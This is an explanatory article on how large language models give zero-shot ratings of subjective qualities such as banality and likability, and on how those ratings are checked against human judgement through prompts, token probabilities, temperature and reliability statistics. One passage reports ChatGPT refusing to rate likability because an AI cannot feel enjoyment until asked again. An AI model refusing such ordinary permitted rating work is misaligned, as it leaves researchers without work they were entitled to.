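# Zero-shot ratings of subjective qualities by large language models, and how they are validated against human judgement

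## What is a zero-shot rating of a subjective quality?

A zero-shot rating is a score that a large language model gives a text on the strength of an instruction alone, with no rated examples to go by. Researchers use such ratings to measure qualities on which readers are the only authority, such as how funny a joke is or how banal a remark. A complete prompt for banality can be this short:

> Banal means obvious, stale or commonplace. Rate how banal the following sentence is on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 = not at all banal, 2 = slightly banal, 3 = moderately banal, 4 = quite banal and 5 = extremely banal. Reply with the number only.
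>
> Sentence: "Life is a journey, so enjoy the ride."

In this illustration the model replies with only the digit 5. To rate ten thousand sentences, a researcher sends the same prompt ten thousand times, changing only the last line, and gets a column of numbers that looks like the one a panel of readers would have produced. The researcher can only find out whether the two columns mean the same thing by asking some readers to rate sentences too.

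Each text to be rated is an *item*, and the model that rates it is the *judge model*. The broader practice of evaluating text with language models is called *LLM-as-a-judge*. A *subjective quality* is a property whose only standard is how people judge it. Banality is subjective, so a reader who finds the sentence about life's journey comforting and gives it a 2 for banality has not made a mistake, whereas someone who miscounts its words has. "Slop" is also a subjective quality. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) treats it as something readers perceive in a text, whether or not a machine wrote it.

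"Zero-shot" means that the prompt contains no rated examples. A *few-shot* prompt shows the model a handful of them before asking about a new text. *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023) tried both kinds on profundity, with a five-point scale much like the one above. Its few-shot prompts began with one, three or five example sentences, such as "This life is nothing short of a summoning rekindling of karmic complexity." *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) uses "zero-shot" slightly more narrowly, for prompts without detailed guidelines or examples. Its rubric-based prompts split a quality such as toxicity into dimensions and ask for a score on each before the overall score. The banality prompt has a one-line definition and five labels but no examples or rubric, so it is zero-shot under both definitions.

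### Common, predictable or trite

The one-line definition does not show that "banal" has several meanings. It can mean that an idea is common, that a text is predictable, or that readers find a text trite, and a text can fit one meaning without fitting the others.

In the Alternative Uses Test, a standard creativity task, participants list uses for an everyday object such as a brick, and an answer counts as original if few other people gave it. Scoring the test is laborious because someone has to decide which answers express the same idea, such as "hold papers down" and "use as a paperweight". Bangash, Veera and colleagues (2025), in *MUSESCORER*, used a language model for this step. For each new answer, their program looks up the ten most similar ideas so far, and the model decides whether the answer rephrases one of them or starts a new group. The program then gives an idea 3 points if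 no more than 1% of participants gave it, 2 points if up to 3% did, 1 point if up to 10% did, and none if it was more common. Neither a person nor the model rates how original the idea feels. In four data sets, the correlations between these scores and human ratings of creativity or originality ran from 0.42 to 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match, so rarity and rated originality are related, but one is a poor substitute for the other.

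Predictability concerns how much a text adds to what already exists. In *Using ai to certify novelty*, a post on the blog *Thoughts*, Manu (2026) defines something as banal if it has low Kolmogorov complexity given everything else out there. Kolmogorov complexity, a concept from the theory of computation, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a text. "Given everything else" means that the program can draw on all existing works without their counting toward its length. A thriller assembled from stock scenes would need only a short program that points to those scenes and joins them together. The definition covers novels, films and music as well as mathematics, but Manu concedes that it is impractical.

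*Surprisal* is a related measure that software can compute. The surprisal of a word is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of the word given the words before it. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. *Glitter* (2026), which applies the idea to the readability of administrative texts, says that predictable prose is easier to follow but may also seem monotonous. However, *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) found only weak correlations between perplexity, a measure built on average surprisal, and readers' ratings of short stories.

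Triteness is a reader's reaction, and the rarity of a phrase's wording can be a poor guide to it. For *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 26 professional writers mark expressions in passages of fiction by people and by language models, then compared the marks with how rare each wording was in collections of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). An increase of one standard deviation in rarity nearly doubled the odds that a writer would judge an expression creative. Yet about 91% of the judgements on the rarest quarter of expressions were negative, partly because an expression also had to make sense and fit its context to count as creative, and many rare phrasings failed for being nonsense rather than stale. More relevant to triteness, about a quarter of the expressions that at least one writer found creative had wording more common than average. One was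 "Even when you're here, you're not here". Its words are very plain, but the writer who marked it valued what it conveyed about the narrator's emotional distance.

The banality prompt asks how trite a sentence is. It doesn't supply a count of how many people have had the thought before, and "stale" describes what a reader feels. The model picks its digit from token probabilities, but these are the probabilities of possible answers to the question and don't measure how predictable the rated sentence is. If the prompt asks for readers' reactions, readers are also the proper check on the rating.

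### Why researchers turned to judge models

Hiring people to rate text takes money and time. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, paid an English teacher $140 to rate 200 short stories, while the best model they could query automatically rated them for less than $5. Recruiting the teachers and collecting their ratings took over a week, compared with a few hours for the model.

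Automatic measures of text quality existed long before zero-shot ratings, but they compare words. BLEU, the best known, counts the runs of words that a text shares with a reference text, typically a human translation. Against the reference "the meeting was postponed", the sentence "they put the meeting off" scores badly although it means the same thing. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* that such measures penalise valid paraphrases. BLEU cannot measure banality, because there is no reference text to compare with.

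Judge models quickly became common in research on text generation. Yang and colleagues examined 3,334 papers in this field from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used a judge model. In 2025, 46% used one and 43% used human evaluation, but only 16% explicitly compared the judge model with people. Papers with a judge model were 1.28 times as likely as others to report human evaluation too, after adjustment for year, task and venue, so models have not simply replaced people. Even so, only 254 of the 433 papers that used both compared them.

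Chiang and Lee's experiment was one of the earliest of its kind, and its basic design is still used. They took 200 writing prompts from a Reddit forum, the stories that people had written for them, and 200 more stories from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Three certified English teachers read a fragment of under 150 words from each story and rated it from 1 to 5 on grammaticality, cohesiveness, likability (how enjoyable it was) and relevance to the prompt. Four language models answered the same questions under the same instructions, including a warning that spammers would have their work rejected. The models replied in free text, and the researchers extracted the ratings from their replies.

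The average likability ratings were as follows.

| Rater | Human-written stories | GPT-2 stories |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 3.78 | 2.59 |
| T0 | 3.18 | 3.00 |
| text-curie-001 | 2.85 | 2.86 |
| text-davinci-003 | 3.99 | 3.84 |
| ChatGPT | 2.44 | 1.59 |

The teachers, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT clearly preferred the human-written stories. The last two were the strongest models of the time. T0 and text-curie-001 showed no clear preference across the four attributes. Chiang and Lee concluded that a good enough model could rate stories much as experts do. The table also supports a weaker conclusion, because text-davinci-003 rated the human-written stories only 0.15 of a point higher than the machine-written ones. That gap is statistically significant, but it is about an eighth of the teachers' gap of 1.19.

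Averages over 200 stories also hide how individual stories were rated. To compare those ratings, Chiang and Lee used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares the number of story pairs that two raters put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. Between text-davinci-003 and the teachers, tau was about 0.4 for relevance but only about 0.2 for likability. Among the teachers themselves it was lower still, at 0.09 for human stories and 0.12 for GPT-2 stories. *Human–human agreement* of this sort is the benchmark for a judge model, because it would be unfair to expect a model to agree with people more closely than they agree with each other. The comparison here slightly favours the model, because its tau uses the average of three teachers' ratings, which is steadier than the single teachers' ratings used in the human figure.

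When asked about likability in the experiment, ChatGPT sometimes refused on the ground that an AI cannot experience enjoyment, and the researchers repeated the question until it gave a number. That number can still be a useful prediction of what readers enjoy, but it would be a stretch to call it a report of the model's own enjoyment.

### Order and level

In the likability table, text-davinci-003 gives higher ratings than the teachers and ChatGPT gives much lower ones, but all three rate the human stories higher. Researchers need separate terms and statistics for how high a rater's scores are overall and which stories the rater scores higher.

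*Reliability* is the extent to which repeated or parallel ratings of the same items agree. *Validity* is the extent to which a rating measures the quality it is named after. A judge model that ignored meaning and counted commas would be perfectly reliable but worthless as a measure of banality. In Chiang and Lee's data, text-davinci-003 gave the same likability rating all three times for 68.5% of the human-written stories, whereas the three teachers were unanimous on 9.5%. The first figure measures the consistency of one model's repeated ratings and the second measures agreement among different people, so the gap does not show that the model's ratings are more valid.

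*Correlation* is how far two raters order and space the items alike, whatever the level of their ratings. *Absolute agreement* is how far they give the same items the same numbers. Suppose that people and a judge model rate six sentences for banality:

| Sentence | People | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| C | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| D | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| E | 4 | 5 | +1 |
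| F | 4 | 5 | +1 |

The usual correlation coefficient, Pearson's *r*, depends only on how far each rating lies from its own rater's average. The people's average is 2.67 and the model's is 3.67, so sentence A lies 1.67 below average for both, and the other sentences match in the same way. The correlation is therefore exactly 1, the highest possible value, even though every one of the model's ratings is a point too high.

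One form of the *intraclass correlation* (ICC) penalises differences in level. It measures the share of all the variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the items. In the example, the variance between sentences is 1.47, the variance between the two raters' averages is 0.50, and the raters don't disagree in any other way. The ICC is therefore 1.47 / (1.47 + 0.50), or about 0.75. Another form, the consistency ICC, ignores the difference in level and would be 1, so readers need to know which form a paper reports.

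*Cohen's kappa* treats the ratings as categories and corrects for chance, using the formula (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Here the observed agreement is zero. Given how often each rater uses each number, they would agree on one sentence in six by chance, so kappa is (0 − 1/6) / (1 − 1/6) = −0.2, lower than the 0 expected from chance. Basic kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as disagreeing as much as a 1 and a 5, which is sensible for unordered labels but harsh for a scale. The correction for chance matters most when one category is rare. In the data of Saakyan and colleagues, the writers marked only 7% of expressions as novel, and two people who each marked 7% at random would agree about 87% of the time.

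So the same twelve numbers yield 1, 0.75 and −0.2. All three are calculated correctly, and the right choice depends on the use. A researcher can rely on the model to identify the most banal of the six sentences. But if every sentence rated 4 or more counts as banal, the model's ratings give three banal sentences and the people's give two. Subtracting one point from each model rating would correct this, but the researcher would need the people's ratings to know how much to subtract.

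Real data show the same pattern. On one data set with 109 participants, Bangash and colleagues computed originality scores from the model's grouping of ideas. These correlated at 0.89 with scores from a human annotator's grouping, higher than the 0.77 between two human annotators, and the consistency ICC was 0.88. But the model-based and human-based scores differed by an average of 1.42 points on a scale from 0 to 15, nearly always in the same direction. The two sets of scores therefore rank participants similarly, but a cut-off taken from the human-based scores would misclassify some participants if applied to the model-based ones.

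## How does a language model arrive at a number from 1 to 5?

A judge model rates a sentence the way it answers any other prompt, by computing how likely each token is to come next. The recorded rating depends on the prompt, the model's probabilities, how the software picks a token, and how a program extracts the number from the reply.

### From the prompt to the digit

The banality prompt defines the quality, states the task, labels the points of the scale, specifies the format of the reply and gives the sentence to be rated. Research prompts tend to have the same parts at greater length. The prompts in *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) are laid out like a form for a human annotator and end with the name of the quality and a colon, so that a number is the natural next token. One of them is closely related to banality. The model rates how engaging a reply in a conversation is on a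 scale from 1 to 3, where 1 means the reply is "generic and dull".

The model splits the prompt into tokens and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. After a clear prompt, most of the probability goes to the digits and a little goes to openings such as "The" or "Score". Changing the prompt's wording or the rating scale can shift these probabilities.

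The software then picks one token, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the more probable ones. Suppose the digits 1 to 5 have probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10. At temperature 1, the software uses these probabilities unchanged, so 40% of replies are a 3. At any other temperature *T* above 0, it raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of 3s rises to 56% and the share of 1s falls below 1%. At a temperature of 2, the share of 3s falls to 30% and the share of 1s rises to 11%. At temperature 0, by convention, the software always takes the most probable token. This makes the ratings more repeatable but does not change the spread of the model's probabilities.

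Finally, a program has to find the digit in the reply, which can be hard because models add other words. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to score journal articles from 1* to 4*, the scale of the UK's national research assessment. One reply was "Score: 3*", in which the digit is the fourth token. The probability of "3" was 0.997 at that position but about 0.0006 at the first, because the reply was likely to open with "Score". A program that reads the probabilities at the wrong position gets a meaningless figure.

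Programs also need a rule for replies they can't parse. In *ReGround* (2026), a model answers A or B to say whether a passage helps to address a peer reviewer's comment. The program ignores stray spaces, looks for the last letter, repeats the request if it finds neither A nor B, and records a failure after a fixed number of attempts. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, instead gave unreadable replies the lowest score. In a study of banality, that rule would count every garbled reply as a rating of "not at all banal", so recording a missing value is safer.

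### One digit or a weighted mean

A researcher can take the digit that the software happened to draw, the most probable digit, or the mean of all five digits weighted by their probabilities. The choice matters most for texts that are close together. In this invented example, a model rates "Grief gets quieter, not smaller" and "Every morning is a fresh start" for banality:

| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most probable digit | Weighted mean |
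|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grief | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 3.25 |
| Morning | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 3 | 3.43 |

For the grief sentence, the weighted mean is 1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.15 + 3 × 0.40 + 4 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.10 = 3.25. If the researcher draws one digit for each sentence at temperature 1, the morning sentence gets the higher banality rating 39% of the time, the grief sentence gets it 30% of the time, and the rest are ties. Using the most probable digit for each sentence removes the randomness but always gives a tie. Only the weighted mean reliably shows that the model tends towards higher ratings for the morning sentence.

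Liu and colleagues introduced the weighted mean in G-Eval, their evaluation method, because they noticed that a single digit, such as 3, often dominated a model's ratings. Models also gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which produced many ties. Liu and colleagues tested the method on SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Their main statistic was the Spearman correlation, which compares two rank orders. Weighting raised the average correlation with the human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. For GPT-4, Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, fell from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues attributed the fall to ties in the unweighted ratings. Tau counts a tie as neither agreement nor disagreement, so ratings with many ties have fewer disagreements counted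 against them.

Wang and colleagues ran a broader test with GPT-4o and three small models. Each judge model compared pairs of chatbot replies, one known to be better, and earned one point for picking the better reply and half a point for a tie. The weighted mean did better than the most probable answer in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the models scored each reply separately from 1 to 9 without giving reasons, weighting raised accuracy on one benchmark from 84% to 88% for GPT-4o and from 72% to 79% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Ties explain most of the gain. GPT-4o's most probable digit was the same for both replies in 17% of pairs, and in those pairs the weighted mean was higher for the better reply about 72% of the time. These benchmarks include programming and safety questions, so they are only indirect evidence about a quality like banality.

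Thelwall and Yang scored 96,800 articles from their titles and abstracts and compared the results with expert opinion, using the average quality score of each article's department because the assessors' scores for individual articles no longer exist. Weighting by token probabilities slightly improved the correlation overall and gave the best results in 24 of 34 fields. It did worst in the arts and humanities, where it gave the best results in only three of ten fields, though some of these were very small. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) still uses the weighted mean as the model's score before correcting for bias.

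The weighted mean treats the step from "not at all" to "slightly" banal as equal to the step from "quite" to "extremely" banal, an assumption that isn't needed just to rank the digits. It also hides the shape of the distribution. A model that gave a probability of 0.44 to 1 and 0.56 to 5 would have a mean of about 3.24, almost the same as the grief sentence, although it would never answer 3. And when a model is nearly certain of one digit, the mean hardly differs from that digit. The article with the reply "Score: 3*" had a weighted mean of 2.997.

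The sum also comes out too low when some of the probability lies on tokens other than digits. If 10% does, the sum for the grief sentence falls from 3.25 to about 2.93, which makes the sentence seem less banal than it should. Thelwall and Yang avoid this by dividing each score's probability by the total probability of all the scores.

### When the interface hides the probabilities

Researchers who run an open model themselves can see every token's probability, but companies decide which probabilities their interfaces return. When Thelwall and Yang wrote in 2025, ChatGPT's interface returned probabilities for at most the five most probable tokens at each position, and Gemini's returned none. If a digit is missing from the top five, its probability is usually small enough to treat as zero.

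If the model's probabilities are unavailable, a researcher can send the same prompt many times at temperature 1 and count how often each digit appears. Liu and colleagues had to do this with GPT-4, using 20 replies per text. The method would fail at temperature 0 because nearly all the replies would be the same.

Twenty replies give only a rough estimate. For the grief and morning sentences, the difference between two averages of 20 replies has a standard error of about 0.29, which is larger than the true difference of 0.18. Halving the error takes four times as many replies, so reducing it to 0.09 would take roughly 210 per sentence. An average of 20 replies is precise enough for a study that correlates ratings over thousands of varied sentences, but not for finding out which of two similar sentences is more banal.

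Thelwall and Yang found that asking the model to state its probabilities in words works badly. They asked ChatGPT for the chance, in percent, that an article belonged in each of the four categories. More than half of the replies gave the same figures: 10% for 1*, 20% for 2*, 40% for 3* and 30% for 4*. When ChatGPT scored those articles directly, over 90% of the scores were 3*. Averages calculated from the stated percentages also matched the departments' scores much less well than ordinary ratings did. The token probabilities came close to predicting how often each score appeared when the researchers repeated the request.

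### When the model writes reasons first

Many prompts ask the model to explain its judgement before giving a digit, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The model then computes the probability of each digit from text that includes the explanation. A 5 is almost certain if the model has written that "life is a journey" is a worn-out metaphor, but a 3 may be more likely if it has written that the sentence is warm and encouraging. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) therefore warns that the probabilities after an explanation are biased towards scores that fit it. The paper's remedy is to sample several complete replies, each with its own reasons, and count how often each score occurs.

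Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o wrote a short explanation before scoring a reply, the standard deviation of its scores for that reply averaged about 0.3 points on the nine-point scale, compared with 0.8 points without an explanation. With so little spread, the weighted mean adds little information beyond the most probable digit. Explanations reduced accuracy most in the small models. On the main benchmark, they lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's weighted means from 79% to 73%, while GPT-4o's barely changed.

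Asking the model for an explanation may still help a researcher who can see only the digit, not its probabilities. On the same benchmark, GPT-4o's most probable digit was right 85% of the time with an explanation and 84% without one. Thelwall and Yang's results fit this pattern. When they used single scores, ChatGPT did better if it could discuss the article first than if it had to give a score immediately, but the immediate score weighted by its probabilities did best.

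Liu and colleagues also describe G-Eval as chain-of-thought, which sometimes causes confusion about its good results. Their model writes a list of evaluation steps, such as "read the news article carefully", once for each task, and the same list goes into the prompt for every text. The model doesn't write reasons about the individual text before scoring it. The steps raised GPT-4's average correlation from 0.500 to 0.514.

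Current reasoning models write at length before they answer, often without being asked, and some interfaces hide that text. The argument for sampling complete replies also applies to these models, because the probability of the final digit depends on the reasoning before it. It is less clear how much the reasoning narrows their ratings. Wang and colleagues used brief explanations from models not trained to reason at length, and longer reasoning that weighs several readings of a sentence might narrow the ratings either less or more.

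### Asking yes or no

A model can also rate a text without writing a number. In *Exploring the Use of Large Language Models for Reference-Free Text Quality Evaluation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked a model whether a story was well written and consistent with its opening, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. They called this an implicit score, and a score the model writes out an explicit score. To rate banality this way, one would ask "Is this sentence banal?"

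Their formula adds up the probabilities of the variants of "yes" among the top five tokens, does the same for "no", and takes the larger of *p*(yes) and 1 − *p*(no). If "yes" has 0.62 and "no" has 0.30, the score is 0.70. This counts the 0.08 on other tokens as a yes, which is debatable. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compares models with people on whether the ordinary meaning of a term covers a given case, and its score is *p*(yes) minus *p*(no). Choosing among the four such formulas it tested made no difference to the correlation with human judgements.

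In Chen and colleagues' experiments, explicit scores generally did better than implicit ones. On stories, the Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.50 for explicit scores and 0.38 for implicit scores. But the explicit scores came from ChatGPT and the implicit ones from text-davinci-003, because ChatGPT's probabilities were not available at the time, so the difference could reflect the model as well as the method. The implicit scores also fell within a narrow range. They did better than the explicit scores on pairs of stories that people had rated almost equally, perhaps because a probability can capture differences that a whole number misses.

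Yes/no questions have a deeper problem when the quality is a matter of degree. The probability of "yes" measures how readily the model applies the word "banal", and a sentence can be clearly banal without being extremely banal. Two sentences that readers would rate 4 and 5 might both get a "yes" with a probability of 0.99. *Prompting from the bench* instead treats the probability as analogous to the share of people who would say yes. That interpretation is better suited to estimating how many readers find a sentence banal than how banal they find it.

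### Comparing a written reaction with anchor sentences

In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) have the model respond in words and use a second program to turn the response into a number. They ask the model to play a consumer with a given age, income and other traits, and to write briefly how likely that consumer is to buy a proposed product. An embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a long list of numbers, then compares this response with five anchor sentences, one for each point of the scale. They call this method semantic similarity rating. To rate banality, one could compare a response such as "I've seen this on a hundred mugs" with anchors that range from delight at a fresh thought to boredom with a cliché.

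*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (Vera Pichardo, 2026) gives the example of a reply to a question about likelihood that begins "Maybe. It depends on whether they have what I need". Its similarities to the anchors for 1 to 5 are 0.838, 0.829, 0.895, 0.816 and 0.812. The anchor for 3 is the closest, but all five values lie within 0.083 of each other because the anchors are about the same subject. In its simplest form, Maier and colleagues' rule subtracts the lowest similarity from each value and rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives probabilities of about 0.20, 0.13, 0.64, 0.03 and 0, and a mean of 2.50. Vera Pichardo's formula favours the closest anchor more strongly and gives a mean of 2.94, so the rating of the same reply depends partly on a technical setting.

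Maier and colleagues tested the semantic similarity method on 57 surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 human participants. When they asked GPT-4o for a digit directly, it nearly always replied 3, with an occasional 2 or 4, whereas most people chose 4 or 5. The similarity between the model's distribution of ratings and the human one, where 1 means identical, was 0.26 for direct ratings and 0.88 for semantic similarity ratings. The ranking of the products improved less. Direct ratings reached 80% of the highest correlation with human ratings that could be expected, and semantic similarity ratings reached 90%. That maximum was based on how well random halves of the human sample agreed with each other.

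A method can closely match the distribution of human ratings and still rank products poorly. In a further experiment, the researchers left out the consumer's age, income and other details, and the ratings from Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the human distribution even better, at 0.91. But the model now gave high ratings to nearly everything, and its ranking of the products fell from 92% to 50% of the attainable correlation.

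Maier and colleagues work for PyMC Labs, a consultancy, and Colgate-Palmolive, which makes personal care products. Both companies could profit from a cheap substitute for consumer panels. The team also adjusted the anchor sentences by hand to fit the same 57 surveys, and acknowledges that it doesn't know how well the method would perform on others. For a different question, about a product's relevance, they wrote new anchors and compared the method with having Gemini turn its own written reaction into a digit. Semantic similarity gave a more realistic distribution, but ranking the products by Gemini's digits was more accurate, reaching 91% of the attainable correlation, compared with 82% for semantic similarity.

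Vera Pichardo tested only the step from words to numbers, using 69 survey answers written by people, each with an intended rating from 1 to 5. Semantic similarity matched the intended rating in 65% to 67% of cases with one embedding model and in 77% with another. When asked directly for a digit, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched it in 87% of cases and GPT-4o in 83%. The wording of the anchors mattered more than any other setting. In a pilot with 17 answers, replacing stiff phrases such as "I am very dissatisfied" with vivid everyday language raised the share of exact matches from 53% to 82%. The test was small and run by one researcher, and results varied from 90% for satisfaction to 33% for importance.

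Vera Pichardo defends the method by arguing that it keeps the rating independent of the model that wrote the text. In a larger experiment with 345 answers written by Claude, semantic similarity matched the intended rating only half the time, while Claude's own ratings matched it 73% of the time. But the errors from semantic similarity nearly cancelled out, leaving its ratings 0.08 points too high on average, while Claude's were 0.23 points too low. This helps explain how a method can reproduce the results of a whole survey and still misjudge many individual answers. A researcher who wants to know which sentences are banal needs accurate individual ratings, so asking for a digit is still the better starting point.

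## Does a text get the same rating when the question is repeated or reworded?

A judge model that rates a sentence 4 for banality may rate it 3 when given the same prompt again. Researchers measure a judge's *test–retest reliability* by sending it the same prompts twice and comparing the two sets of ratings. The rating may also change if the researcher asks for a number on a different scale, such as 0 to 10, or asks how original the sentence is and reverses the score.

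### Why identical prompts get different replies

Most of the variation comes from sampling. At temperature 1, two runs would give the grief sentence from the previous section the same digit 28.5% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that to 42%, and at temperature 0 it should be 100%.

In practice, a text often gets a different rating when the question is repeated, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234, which it rounds back to 1,230, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s together first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. A language model computes its probabilities from a huge number of sums like these, so the order of addition slightly affects the result.

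Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from an AI company, explains why the order changes. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the programs that do the sums divide up the work differently depending on the batch's size, which depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. When the company repeated one large multiplication a thousand times on the same chip, the result was identical every time, which is evidence against the common explanation that the order changes because parallel processors finish in a random order.

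These rounding differences are tiny. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they can change the chosen token only when the two most probable tokens are almost tied. At temperature 0, they could change the rating of a sentence with probabilities of 0.3501 for the digit 3 and 0.3500 for the digit 4, but not the rating of the grief sentence, whose two most probable digits have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.30. The probability-weighted mean hardly changes in either case, which is another reason to prefer it when the probabilities are available.

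Repeated runs of the same prompt have many more chances to diverge when the model reasons before it answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that a small rounding difference early in a model's reasoning can change the rest of it. When two words are almost equally likely, the rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and that choice can change the final rating.

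Researchers can't always choose the temperature. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), an experiment on grading students' programming work, the GPT-5 models could not be run at a temperature below 1. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) used three of its judge models through a service that set the temperature itself and did not report it. Software may also store a reply and return it when the same prompt is sent again, which makes a judge look perfectly stable, so Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) turned this feature off before repeating their prompts in *Reliability without Validity*.

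### How often the ratings change

*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) shows the effect of temperature most directly. A judge model scored 30 chatbot replies for sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or giving in to them, five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of a reply's five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The average scores still put the replies in much the same order, and their rank correlation with the intended levels of sycophancy was about 0.88 at every temperature. However, those three levels were widely separated, which made the order easier to preserve than it would be for 30 similar mottos.

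Other studies at temperature 0 also found stable ratings. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the alignment of the same answers three times, and 94% of the scores were identical in all three runs. Norman and colleagues had 16 judge models choose the better of two replies, three to five times per pair. Average test–retest reliability was 0.943 on MT-Bench, where human preference is the standard, and 0.911 on JudgeBench, where one reply is objectively correct.

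Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, report much worse results for three open models, each run three times with sampling on. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but can handle more than two sets of ratings. On whether a summary was consistent with its article, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On MT-Bench it was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, and even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the pairs. Sampling probably explains much of the difference from Norman and colleagues' 0.943 on the same benchmark, but they also used different models and suppressed their judges' reasoning.

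Reliability also depends on the quality being rated. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's tests, three models rated summaries from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 rated coherence fairly consistently, but all three models rated fluency very inconsistently. Scores on factual tasks can be more consistent. In *ListQA* (2026), a judge model checked lists of facts five times at temperature 0.7, and 86% to 90% of the items got the same score every time.

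The measured consistency of ratings also depends on how a study counts agreement. In *Beyond Unit Tests*, GPT-4.1 gave 65.2% of 23 students the same total in all five runs, and GPT-5 did so for 13.0%. This is a strict test, because a change in the score for any one question can change the total. The largest gap between a student's highest and lowest totals was 1 point with GPT-4.1 and 5 points with GPT-5. GPT-4.1 could run at temperature 0 and GPT-5 could not, but since they are different models, temperature may not explain the whole difference.

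The evidence closest to banality comes from Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025). *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* had Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge 20 solutions to practical problems, such as using household objects for purposes they weren't designed for, three times each. All three judgements matched for only 40% of the solutions, and more than half of those consistent judgements were wrong. With only 20 solutions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 61%.

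### What averaging removes

Averaging several runs makes a rating more reliable, and a simple model shows by how much. Suppose that in a single run, differences between sentences account for 60% of the variance in the ratings and random variation accounts for 40%. The reliability of one run is then 0.60. The mean of five runs keeps all the variance between sentences but only a fifth of the random variance, so its reliability is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.40/5), or 0.88. The *Spearman–Brown formula* gives the same answer for any single-run reliability *r* and any number of runs *k*:

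> reliability of the mean = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.60 and *k* = 5, that is 3.0 / 3.4 = 0.88. The gains shrink quickly:

| Runs averaged | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The formula assumes that every run is equally reliable and that the errors in different runs are independent. Runs at temperature 0 mostly share the same errors, so averaging them adds almost no information.

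Reliability also depends on which texts are rated. Suppose the random variation in a judge's ratings has a variance of 0.25. In a mixed collection of jokes, proverbs and research abstracts, where the variance between texts is 1, reliability is 1 / 1.25 = 0.80. In a collection of mottos only, where the variance between texts is 0.25, it is 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.50. The random variation is the same in both collections, but reliability is lower for the mottos because they differ less from one another in the quality being rated.

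Averaging can't remove an error that every run shares. If a model rates any sentence that mentions love one point too high for banality, the mean of all five runs is also one point too high. The formula counts this error as a real difference between sentences because it appears in every run.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured both kinds of error. Twelve judge models each scored 977 Brazilian school essays three times at temperature 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli then divided the variance in the scores by its source:

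| Source of variance | Variance | Does averaging one judge's runs reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays and their topics | 14,552 | No |
| A judge's general harshness or leniency | 4,048 | No |
| A judge's own view of particular essays | 3,471 | No |
| A judge's own view of particular topics | 245 | No |
| Variation between runs | 1,877 | Yes |

Averaging five runs would cut the last figure to about 375. It would not reduce the variance from individual judges rating particular essays unusually high or low, which is almost twice the variance from repeated runs. Nine of the judges needed only one run for a reliability of 0.80, and the other three needed two. But the judges' correlations with the human scores were only between 0.47 and 0.56, perhaps partly because each essay had just one set of human scores.

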